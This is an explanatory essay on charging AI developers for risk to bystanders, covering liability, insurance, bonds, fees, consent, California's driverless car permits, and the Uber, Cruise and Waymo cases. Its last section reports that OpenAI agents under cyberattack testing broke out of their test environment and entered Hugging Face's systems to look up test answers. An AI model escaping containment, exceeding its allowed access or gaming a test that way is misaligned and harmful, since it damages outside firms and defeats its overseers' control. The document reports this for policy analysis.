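# Making AI developers pay for the risk their tests and deployments put on bystanders

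## Bystander risk, four ways to charge for it, and the question of consent

AI developers cannot learn everything about a system in the laboratory, so they try it out in places where other people live and work. Some of the risk then falls on people and firms not involved in the trial. Factories, railways and cars raised the same problem earlier, and governments responded with four tools that make whoever creates a risk pay for it: damages, compulsory insurance, bonds and fees. All four could apply to AI developers too.

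A company that wants to run robotaxis, which are cars that carry paying passengers without a human driver, might test a few dozen of them on city streets. The cars share the road with cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers, and sooner or later one of the cars will hit somebody. Another company might test AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions themselves, such as running code or using websites. The agents need an internet connection to do this, so an agent that acts in a way nobody intended can reach other firms' computers, where it might guess a password, overwrite a database or knock a service offline.

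The cyclist and the outside firm are bystanders, meaning people or organisations exposed to a test or deployment that they don't run, don't use and haven't agreed to. The robotaxi's passenger is a user, and so is a deployer, a business that runs the agent in its own service and gives it access to its own files. Users choose the system and can stop using it. A test may also have enrolled subjects, whom the developer has recruited, told about the test and asked for a signature. One incident can harm all of these groups. If an agent wipes a deployer's server, the deployer is harmed as a user, and its customers, whose records were on the server and who had never heard of the agent, are harmed as bystanders.

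### A cost that falls on someone else

Suppose the robotaxi company is deciding whether to fit extra sensors that pick out pedestrians at night. (All the figures are invented.) The sensors cost $50,000 for the length of the test, and they reduce the chance that a car hits a pedestrian during the test from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. A crash would cost the company $1 million in wrecked equipment and lost time, and the pedestrian $10 million. The expected harm, which is the chance of each possible loss multiplied by its size and added up, is as follows.

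| | Company | Pedestrians | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the sensors | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss avoided | $10,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Net gain from fitting them | −$40,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |

A company that considers only its own finances will not spend $50,000 on sensors to save itself $10,000. It leaves the sensors off, and the company and everyone else are together $60,000 worse off. This can happen even if nobody at the company is callous. The $100,000 in the middle column is an externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people other than whoever decides on the activity. If the company has to pay for the pedestrian's injuries, it internalizes the cost, meaning that it bears the cost and so takes it into account when deciding. Spending $50,000 then saves the company $110,000, so it buys the sensors.

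The externality also distorts the decision whether to test at all. Even with the sensors on, the test has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million injury, so the expected harm to bystanders is $100,000. If the test would earn the company $80,000 after its own costs, the company has a reason to run it, even though it produces an expected net loss of $20,000 when the harm to pedestrians is included.

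Customers put some pressure on companies to make their products safe, since people don't want to ride in dangerous cars. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains the limits of this pressure. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, the American firm whose mark appears on electrical goods, for rigorous tests because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people a bad toaster would burn. Much of the risk from advanced AI falls on third parties instead. In Weil's example, an AI model goes rogue and attacks a company's computers without directly harming its developer or user, so neither has suffered a loss that would make them demand a safer model.

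Crash-test star ratings have pushed car manufacturers beyond the legal minimum, but the competition has often done more for the safety of drivers and passengers than for people outside the car, according to the UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022). In the United States, road use has on average become safer for drivers since 2000 and more dangerous for pedestrians. This is what one would expect if buyers' preferences were the cause, but it doesn't prove that they were, because many other things changed on American roads in those years. Publicity gives manufacturers some reason to protect pedestrians, because a pedestrian's death makes the news and the manufacturer loses customers, but an AI agent that quietly corrupts a stranger's database may never make the news.

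### Four ways to charge

Liability is the developer's duty to pay an injured bystander after harm has happened, through a settlement or a court judgment. Under negligence the developer pays only if it took too little care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

Compulsory insurance supplements liability. The developer must buy a policy before the test, and after an accident the insurer pays the bystander up to the policy's limit. This helps when a developer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages it may owe. A company with $5 million in assets loses no more from a $50 million judgment than from a $5 million one.

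With a surety bond, the law also makes the developer arrange for someone else's money before the test, and the bystander collects after the harm. But here the surety, the third party that promised the money, can then demand it back from the developer. A deposit involves no third party. The developer locks up its own cash and gets it back if nothing goes wrong.

A fee (economists call it a Pigouvian fee, after Arthur Pigou) is a charge for each unit of exposure, such as a mile driven or an agent run, equal to the harm that unit is expected to do to others. The developer pays it to a public body whether or not an accident follows. Injured bystanders receive none of the money unless the law directs it to them.

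A government can combine these four ways of charging, and permits for driverless cars already combine some of them. Under all four, the test goes ahead and the developer pays. Whoever designs a scheme has to decide first whether that is acceptable for the risk in question, because some tests should go ahead only with the bystanders' permission, and others should be forbidden.

### When may a developer pay instead of asking?

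*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) provides the standard way to frame this choice. When two people's interests conflict, the state has to decide whose interest prevails, and that person holds an entitlement. Doing nothing is also a decision, because a law that leaves a crash victim to bear the loss gives the injurer an entitlement to be free of liability. The state must then choose how to protect the entitlement, and Calabresi and Melamed distinguish three ways.

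- Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. The holder can refuse.
- Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement without asking, provided they pay a value that a court or other public body sets. It does not help the holder to object that they would have asked for more.
- An inalienable entitlement may not change hands even between a willing buyer and a willing seller.

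The same thing can have all three protections in different circumstances. An owner can refuse to sell a house to a neighbour, cannot refuse the government when it takes the house for a public purpose and pays for it, and cannot make a valid sale while drunk.

Giving everyone a right of refusal over everything could block many worthwhile activities. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate this with a town that wants to turn a tract of land into a park. A thousand people each own a parcel they value at $8,000, so the land is worth $8 million to them. The town's 100,000 citizens would each pay $100, or $10 million in total. Everybody could gain from a sale, but it may never happen because each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the extra $2 million. The holdout problem disappears if the state sets the price. Accidents are a harder version of the same case. A driver with no right to risk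 an injury would have to find everyone the car might hit and buy, in advance, the right to injure them. These negotiations would cost so much that they would rule out many activities worth having, so the law lets people drive and makes them pay for injuries afterwards. But the payment follows a public estimate of the loss, which can be far less than the victim would have demanded.

The reasoning fits the robotaxi almost exactly. A company cannot negotiate with every pedestrian in a city, and a single refusal would end the test. Calabresi and Melamed would also put the cost on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, which is the company, because it chooses the software, speed and hours.

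Whether developers of AI agents need consent or can simply pay for the harm should depend on how hard it is to ask first. In most countries breaking into a computer is a crime whatever the intruder offers to pay, so the owner is protected by a property rule. Calabresi and Melamed explain criminal penalties for theft the same way, because a thief who only had to pay the value of the goods could turn any owner's right of refusal into a forced sale. When an agent wanders into a stranger's server, though, the developer may see an accident where the owner sees a burglary. Security firms get written permission before they attack their clients' networks. A developer that picks the systems its agents will work on can get permission too, and has no excuse for paying instead. Payment makes sense for systems that nobody could have named in advance.

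They also give two reasons to forbid a transaction outright. The first is that the harm to third parties so plainly exceeds the benefit that setting up a system to price it would be a waste. The second is that no public body can put an acceptable, non-arbitrary figure on the harm. The first reason comes closer to covering a test that could do more damage than any developer could repair.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick started from individual rights and asked why an injurer who fully compensates the victim should ever need consent. He gave two reasons relevant here. First, full compensation only returns victims to where they started, so the injurer keeps the whole gain from the exchange, which the seller would have shared in a voluntary sale. Second, a rule that permits injury for a price spreads fear. If anyone may break an arm as long as they pay, people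 will fear for their arms, and those who are never injured will get nothing for that fear. Nozick concluded that acts people would dread even with compensation guaranteed should require consent beforehand.

He found risk harder to deal with, because almost any action carries some chance of hurting someone, and he saw no principled way for a theory of rights to set the probability at which a risk becomes too great. Instead, he set out the possible policies. Society can forbid the risky act, permit it if the actor compensates the people it hurts, or permit it if the actor compensates everyone it puts at risk, hurt or not. The second policy is liability. The third is close to a fee whose proceeds go to the people exposed, and it addresses the worry about fear in a way that liability cannot.

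Developers could appeal to another of Nozick's principles, that someone may be owed compensation when society forbids them to do something because it *might* hurt others, as when the law keeps a person with epilepsy from driving. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Fraser Institute, 2023) explains that he used this principle to defend a minimal state, which may stop people from enforcing their own rights because doing so endangers and frightens their neighbours, but must then compensate them. The principle protects people who lose an ordinary part of life that nearly everyone else enjoys. A company that cannot test its robotaxi loses a business opportunity, so its claim to compensation looks weak.

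### Consent in research ethics and in EU law

Medical researchers are not allowed to experiment on people and simply pay for the damage afterwards. Millar and Heppner (2023) argue in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* that public tests of AI systems should meet three requirements borrowed from medical trials if they put people's physical or mental wellbeing at significant risk. Their main example is the Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona in 2018.

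The first requirement is informed consent. At a minimum, developers must tell people that they are subjects of an experiment, describe its nature and purpose, explain the foreseeable risks and give them a real chance to opt out. Millar and Heppner apply this to an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether their moods would change. Facebook could have asked all of them, but Uber had no way to ask Herzberg, and the consent principle doesn't provide one.

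The second requirement, the standard of care, protects bystanders much more because it works without any contact with them. In a drug trial, patients must not lose an established treatment in order to try an experimental one. Uber's car was a Volvo with built-in collision detection and emergency braking, which Uber had switched off so that they would not interfere with its experimental software. The chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety thought the Volvo system might have prevented the death. Millar and Heppner's rule would have required Uber to leave that system on.

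The third is adverse event reporting. Developers should report harms publicly, and a test should stop if harm exceeds an agreed threshold. Millar and Heppner exclude economic losses only to keep their paper manageable, but this leaves out most of the harm an agent can do to an outside firm. The standard of care still carries over easily. For an agent, access controls, monitoring and the barriers around a test environment correspond to the Volvo's emergency brake. Weil attributes the July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to weakened safeguards and breached containment.

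The EU AI Act requires informed consent from the subjects of some AI tests. Under Article 60, a provider (roughly, the developer) must get this consent before testing a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions ahead of its release, and subjects can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. A national authority must also approve the test and a written testing plan, although 30 days without a reply count as approval where national law allows that. The test may last six months, with one extension of six more. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. After a serious incident, it must report the incident and either fix the problem at once or suspend or end the test. Article 61 lists what subjects must be told beforehand, including the aims and duration of the test, any inconvenience, and their right to refuse, and it entitles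 them to a copy of the dated consent. Police tests don't need consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test has no negative effect on the subjects and the police delete the subjects' data afterwards.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed these rules in the summer of 2026. It extended Article 60 from the Act's own list of high-risk uses to AI in many products already covered by EU safety law, and added an Article 60a for a further group of products that includes motor vehicles. Member states may now permit road tests under national frameworks, which must keep the consent, withdrawal, incident and liability rules. These frameworks need not keep the condition about reversing the system's decisions, and it is hard to see how a car could meet it.

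None of this gives bystanders a say. The Act defines a subject as a natural person who participates in the test. Counting a pedestrian who walks past a robotaxi as a participant would make every road test illegal, because nobody can get signed consent from a whole street, and Article 60a exists to make road tests possible. A firm whose server an agent attacks cannot be a subject because it is not a natural person. Most general-purpose agents would not come under Article 60 anyway, because it covers only high-risk systems. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act also exempts testing before release unless it takes place in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as those outside a laboratory or simulated environment. On paper, then, a test in a simulated network is not a real-world test even if the agent breaks out.

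The last paragraph of Article 60 does make the provider liable for any damage in the course of the test "under applicable Union and national liability law", so bystanders must rely on whatever liability law applies in their country. The article does not specify whether liability is strict or based on negligence, and it does not require insurance or a bond.

### The reply from ordinary traffic

Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission before driving past them. Factories, airlines and builders also put strangers at some small risk, and if every stranger could refuse, there would be no factories or airlines. Robotaxis may also eventually make the roads much safer, in which case each year of delay would lead to more deaths. Why should a robotaxi company be held to a stricter standard than a teenager with a new licence?

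This argument succeeds against requiring individual consent from bystanders, at least while the risk to each of them is small, but it does not show that developers may test without paying. A teenage driver needs a licence, and nearly every American state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, so the traffic precedent includes a duty to pay. Drivers also put each other at roughly equal risk and each get to drive in return, whereas a pedestrian puts a robotaxi company at no comparable risk. The danger from ordinary traffic is well measured, while a company runs a test partly because it does not yet know how dangerous its system is.

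How much extra safety people may fairly demand is an open question. The UK Government report says that no evidence can settle how safe is safe enough. It suggests that if people come to see self-driving cars as they see trains or aircraft, they could expect them to be a hundred times safer than cars with human drivers. In a survey of 4,860 British people that the report cites, 55 per cent said they would be uncomfortable sharing the road with self-driving vehicles. Such discomfort is weaker than a refusal, but it falls short of the tacit acceptance that people give ordinary cars.

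Emergency medicine offers a middle way. Researchers who test treatments on unconscious patients cannot get their consent, so American rules allow an ethics board to approve such a study after consultation with the community its participants will come from, and require the researchers to publish the results. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, apply this to self-driving cars. Riders can consent before they get in, but passers-by cannot. Approval by public authorities can stand in for the consent of passers-by if the authorities have the facts, which is one reason Goedicke and colleagues want companies to share their test data. A city council that approves a trial still binds residents who voted against it, as it does with its other decisions about the streets.

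Collective consent cannot substitute for individual consent when the risk comes from an internet-connected agent, because the firms it can reach are spread over the whole world and have no common elected council. Since neither kind of consent is available, protecting bystanders depends entirely on the developer's duty to contain the agent and its duty to pay when containment fails.

### Three tests before choosing an instrument

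**Is the harm compensable?** Money can replace a wing mirror or a day's lost sales, but it cannot restore a dead pedestrian. Even so, courts award money for road deaths after they happen, and people routinely accept money for small increases in their own risk. For death and serious injury, the decision should therefore depend on the risk to each person beforehand. Payment is defensible if that risk is comparable to those they already run in traffic, but not if a test would put particular people in serious danger. The developer must also be able to pay, and the victim must be able to show who did the damage. An outside firm may never learn that an agent caused its outage, so a right to sue is of little use to it. A fee would still make the developer bear the cost, since it does not depend on anyone tracing the harm. Where no payment could cover the loss, the authority should forbid the test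 or require containment that makes the loss impossible.

**Can the people exposed avoid the risk, or can the developer ask for their consent?** Labels on the cars and public notice of the test area and hours help a nervous cyclist choose another route, but they don't help people who live on the test route. A firm cannot avoid AI agents without leaving the internet, but the developer can confine its agents to systems whose owners have agreed. Where asking is that easy, a scheme should require consent and treat any agent activity outside those systems as a breach, with compensation owed as well. Where asking is impossible, the permit should require the standard of care, regardless of how much the developer is willing to pay.

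**Do the people who bear the risk share in the benefit?** Goedicke and colleagues object that the public carries the risk of road tests while the companies keep most of what they learn. City residents may later get a taxi service and safer streets, and sharing safety data would bring some of those benefits sooner. But if an agent disrupts the records system of a hospital in a country where the developer sells nothing, the hospital gets no benefit. Nozick's complaint about who keeps the gain is strong here, because damages that only restore the hospital's losses leave the developer with all the profit from the test. That is a reason to set payments above compensation, or to spend the fees on protecting the kind of organisation the tests endanger.

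## How driverless car permits make testers answer for harm

California has issued permits for driverless car tests since 2014. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rewritten rules on 28 April 2026, which it describes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test first with a human in the driver's seat and then with the seat empty before it may sell rides. An ordinary car must cover 50,000 miles at each test stage, and a heavy truck, which the state previously excluded from the programme, must cover 500,000.

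### With a driver in the seat

Under California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must first test its car in controlled conditions before taking it onto public roads. The tests must imitate, as closely as practicable, the conditions the car will meet on the road, known as its operational design domain, and the company must reasonably conclude that the car is safe in that domain. A domain might be downtown streets in dry weather or a single freeway at night.

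The company then applies for a permit to test with a driver, listing every driver and every car with its software version. Drivers need three years with a valid licence, a nearly clean record and ten years without a conviction for drink- or drug-driving. The company must train them in defensive driving and the system's limits, and they must be able to take over immediately while at the wheel. Members of the public may ride along, but the company can't charge them, so it gains little from extra miles except what it learns.

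The application must also describe a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It covers 14 areas, including cybersecurity, software testing and what the company does after a crash. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, contrasts this with the federal approach. For nearly a decade the national road safety regulator has encouraged carmakers to submit safety self-assessments, but it neither requires nor approves them, and those it receives tend to be high-level. California's DMV will evaluate the substance of the safety case and can bring in outside experts. It will decide whether the car poses an "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that phrase, so the officials who read the safety case have a lot of discretion.

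Next, the company must meet a financial responsibility requirement, which means proving in advance that it can pay up to $5 million in damages for death, injury or property damage. It can use an insurance policy, a surety bond or, if its finances are strong enough, a certificate of self-insurance, but not a cash deposit in place of a bond. The $5 million applies to the manufacturer as a whole, so a company with 300 cars on the road must show the same amount as a company with three.

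The application fee is $3,600 for up to ten cars and 20 drivers, plus $50 for each further batch of that size. The permit lasts two years and costs another $3,600 to renew. The initial fee was the same in the January 2025 version of the California Code of Regulations' *Manufacturer's Testing Permit Application*, so the 2026 rewrite gave officials much more work without raising the fee.

### With the seat empty

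A permit for driverless testing requires 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a driver on board, spread across the whole domain in which the empty car will run. Vehicles that can't exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000. Heavy trucks need 500,000, of which up to 400,000 can be driven in other states. The company must report what happened during this testing, including system failures, collisions and sudden braking over the previous year, and pay another $3,600 for up to ten cars. It must also keep its permit for testing with a driver valid.

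Because nobody is on board to deal with police or fire crews, the company must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message. It must also publish instructions for approaching and disabling the car, and notify the local authorities in writing which roads it will use, at what hours and with how many cars. The city can't use that notice to refuse the test. In the terms of the previous section, residents get information and an outlet for complaint, but no collective consent.

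A company needs new approval for seven kinds of change, including a new area, a new type of road, different hours and a top speed increase of more than 15 miles per hour. An ordinary car has to complete another 25,000 miles with a driver on board before the company can apply for one of these changes. The processing fee is $70.

Selling rides to the public counts as deployment, which the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* governs. A driverless car must cover another 50,000 miles with no one in the driver's seat, bringing its test total to at least 100,000 miles before it carries paying passengers. The company must submit its safety case again and pay $3,275 for the permit, which doesn't expire, and the same amount for each amendment. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride services.

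The deployment rules again require proof that the company can pay. California Code of Regulations' *Financial Requirements for a Permit to Deploy Autonomous Vehicles on Public Roads*, an earlier text of the same rule, does not include the amount, which the state's Vehicle Code sets at $5 million. This is in addition to the proof required for testing and the ordinary insurance every car owner must have.

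These rules may not last. Inside Global Tech reports that the California Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, have vowed to go to court, and that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

### What the state finds out

Companies must submit their federal crash reports, and their cars must store the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years. Each month, companies also report how many miles they drove, each time a test driver took over because the system had failed, and each time an empty car got stuck in a live traffic lane. For each stuck car, they must report whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire station and whether it stopped on railway tracks.

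The reports also cover hard braking, if the car slows by at least three metres per second (about seven miles per hour) on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Most of these events hurt nobody. Some are near misses, which did little harm but could easily have done much more. Near misses are far more common than injuries, so studying them is a faster way to learn about a new system than waiting for someone to get hurt.

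On 1 July 2026, police officers began issuing notices of noncompliance to driverless car companies whose cars break traffic laws. Before then, an officer who saw a driverless car break a traffic law had nobody to ticket, as police in San Bruno found in September 2025 when they stopped a Waymo robotaxi after an illegal U-turn. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked it as urgent. The rule itself contains no fine, although the DMV's announcement describes the change as citing companies for moving violations.

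Parking tickets do carry a fine. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 of them between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, totalling $957,008, or about $115 each, according to city figures reported in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). By contrast, a robotaxi's owner pays nothing directly when the car runs a red light in front of a police officer. Waymo received almost as many parking tickets in the first six and a half months of 2026 as in all of 2025, but it was also expanding, so we can't tell from the totals whether the fines affect where its cars stop.

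### Which requirements put a price on harm

Very few of them do. The table sorts the main ones by what they chiefly achieve.

| Requirement | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Proof of ability to pay $5 million | Makes sure the money exists once a court or a settlement has priced the harm |
| Safety driver, mileage at each stage, approved domain, no fares during tests | Limits exposure before anything goes wrong |
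| Smaller fleet, road bans, suspension | Limits exposure afterwards |
| Safety case, monthly reports, crash data, police notices | Produces information |
| Application fees | Pays for processing |

The proof of ability to pay is the only permit requirement tied to the size of a bystander's loss, and ordinary liability law determines how much the company owes. If no court would hold the company liable, it pays out none of the $5 million. The permit sets no price on harm that rarely leads to a lawsuit. For example, when a stalled robotaxi delays a fire engine by four minutes, the company just records the delay on a form.

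The fees are too small to affect a company's decisions, and they don't rise with mileage. In a hypothetical example, a company that runs 100 test cars for two years, each covering 30,000 miles a year, would pay $4,050 to test with a driver, which is less than a tenth of a cent per mile. The fee gives the company no reason to drive less or to use quieter streets.

The mileage rules do more to protect bystanders, but they also require a company to expose bystanders to 100,000 miles of driving by a system it does not yet fully understand. For half of that distance, nobody is at the wheel. The staging makes sense because the first half, with a driver ready to intervene, should reveal the common faults, but neither half is long enough to measure how often the car would kill someone.

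### Uber in Tempe

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person was monitoring each car. California's DMV revoked the registration of 16 cars. Uber moved them to Arizona, where no permit was necessary and the governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed them. The California permit cost $150 at the time, so the fee can't have been the obstacle. Uber probably objected more to the public reports that the permit required.

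On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated. But the system repeatedly reclassified her, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone that was streaming a television programme. She was alone in the car because Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one some months earlier. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and driver supervision, and Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight of the tests.

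Prosecutors charged only the driver. The county attorney who reviewed the case decided in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death for an undisclosed sum, so insurers, regulators and rival companies could not learn from the settlement what a death in a road test costs.

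Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's tests eight days after the death but put no new conditions on other companies. An order he had signed on 1 March, before the crash, let companies run cars with nobody inside if they stated in writing that the cars could obey traffic law and would come to a safe stop if the system failed. A 2021 state law kept that approach and required companies to submit a plan for how police should deal with the cars. Arizona still does not require a minimum test mileage or a safety case.

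California's present rules would have helped Herzberg only in part. The required proof that a company can pay $5 million in damages would have changed nothing, because Uber could pay and did. The safety case might have mattered. It must cover how people interact with the system and how the company manages safety, which is where the NTSB found Uber weakest, and a competent reviewer could have asked what would happen if the only person in the car stopped watching the road. The rules for safety drivers would have allowed Uber's arrangement, because they require training and attention but not a second employee or a camera monitoring the driver. Oddly, the California DMV does require companies to assess fatigue among staff who drive the cars remotely.

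### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, held both of the DMV's driverless permits when the accident happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

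Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said that they showed video only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its reasons included the danger of the cars and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver. Two days later it stopped its driverless cars across the United States, and by the end of the year it had lost its chief executive and laid off about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff.

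The bills arrived over the following year.

| Payment | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, for withholding information | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for incomplete crash reports | September 2024 | $1,500,000 |
| Criminal fine, for a false report to a federal investigation | November 2024 | $500,000 |
| **All fines** | | **$2,112,500** |
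| Settlement with the injured woman, as reported in the press | May 2024 | $8 million to $12 million |

All three fines punished Cruise for what it told officials or failed to tell them. None was for running a woman over or for software that pulled over with her under the car. The settlement was the only payment tied to her injuries. It was well above the $5 million that California required Cruise to prove it could pay, so she depended on GM's funding of Cruise for part of it.

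In December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The accident was therefore one cause among several, and GM might have left the business even if it hadn't happened.

### What a permit is worth

Even so, the fines look small beside the cost of being off the road. GM's operating loss on Cruise in 2023 was about $2.7 billion, or $7.4 million a day, so the three fines together equalled about seven hours of losses, and the settlement equalled a day or two. A company spending at this rate to try to build a robotaxi business has much more to fear from a suspension than from any fine or lawsuit of this size, because each idle month uses up money and lets competitors get ahead.

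Uber's experience supports this, though less clearly. It closed its Arizona operation in May 2018 and laid off about 300 people. It resumed road tests in Pittsburgh that December, and in April 2019 investors valued its self-driving unit at $7.25 billion, so a death had not ruined the unit. Uber handed the unit to a rival, Aurora, at the end of 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

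But suspension is a poor way to make developers pay for harm, because its cost depends on how much the company has at stake rather than how much bystanders stand to lose. A start-up that is nearly out of money risks little by losing its permit, while a company with billions invested risks far more than the damage any single crash could do. This gives the larger company a reason to be careful, but also a reason to keep quiet about accidents. Suppose that losing the permit would cost a company $1 billion (again an invented figure) and that playing down an accident would make the loss one percentage point less likely. Playing it down would then be worth $10 million to the company, nearly five times what Cruise paid in fines.

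Withholding information about a fault is risky mainly because the DMV can suspend a company's permit for the withholding itself, as it did with Cruise. This deters companies only if the truth comes out some other way. Cruise's accident left a woman injured on a busy street, in front of witnesses. A fault that leaves no victim at the scene would be easier to hide, which is a good reason to value California's requirements that companies keep sensor data and file monthly reports.

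Milder penalties also reduce the temptation. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can order a company to cut its fleet, keep its cars off certain roads or off the road at certain hours, or put a person back in the car. It can act without notice if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. Otherwise it must give 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit and 30 before suspending a deployment permit, and the company can demand a hearing.

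In November 2026 the DMV used the new power on Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco, as Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had already paused freeway rides and recalled its software earlier in the year over the same problem with construction zones. On 11 November the DMV barred its driverless cars from California's freeways. The ban covers both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

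Waymo stressed that nobody had been hurt and said there had been no collision near the construction site (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). With no injuries to compensate, a lawsuit would have had little basis, so liability alone would have left the company to decide how urgent the fault was. The restriction stopped only the risky part of the service. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and the company still tests on freeways with staff in the driver's seat. It also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority.

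To get the freeways back, Waymo must show that its cars reliably recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles. The restriction is a better incentive than a fixed fine because its cost keeps growing until Waymo fixes the fault. Its weakness is that the DMV has set no timetable for its decision, and each week officials spend reviewing the evidence costs Waymo as much as a week in which the danger remains.

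### Arizona, Britain and Shenzhen

Arizona relies on the insurance it requires for any car on its roads, which must cover at least $25,000 for one injured person and $50,000 for everyone injured in a crash. Testing with a safety driver requires no state permit or permit fee. This system works if the tester is rich enough to pay for harm beyond its insurance. If a poor company's car with minimum cover had dragged the woman in San Francisco, the insurer would have owed her less than one per cent of what Cruise reportedly paid.

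Britain requires far more cover. Every motor policy must cover unlimited injury claims by other people and at least £1.2 million of property damage per accident. For cars the government has approved as self-driving, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to find out whether the fault lay in the software or a sensor.

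The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 added permits for automated passenger services, which let companies carry passengers without a driver for up to five years at a time. If the service resembles a taxi, the permit needs the local licensing authority's consent. A city can therefore refuse such a service, whereas a Californian city can't block one by replying to a company's letter.

Shenzhen, in southern China, applies national rules from 2021 that require each test car to have accident insurance of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or a letter of guarantee for the same sum. Under the city's own 2022 regulation, if a fully driverless car is at fault in a crash, its owner or manager must pay the victim, and can then claim the money back from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

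None of the three places charges testers for each mile their cars drive, and neither does California. They differ mainly in how the required insurance grows with the fleet. A fleet of 100 cars carries about $70 million of insurance in Shenzhen, against $5 million under a Californian testing permit, so Shenzhen's victims are better protected if a software fault causes many crashes at once. But each Shenzhen car's policy has to pay at most about $700,000, so the victim of a single severe crash has about seven times as much insurance to claim against in California.

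## The 2026 agent incidents and who bore their costs

Developers of AI agents don't need a permit like the one California requires for driverless cars. When agents under test began breaking into outside firms' computers in 2026, no law had required their developers to show beforehand that they could pay for the damage, so the developers mostly decided for themselves what to offer those firms.

The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a lawsuit summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

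### The bill at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the response. Staff closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, cancelled and replaced the exposed credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. The company brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to the police. It also had to reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial AI models were no help because their safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face did the analysis on its own machines with an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

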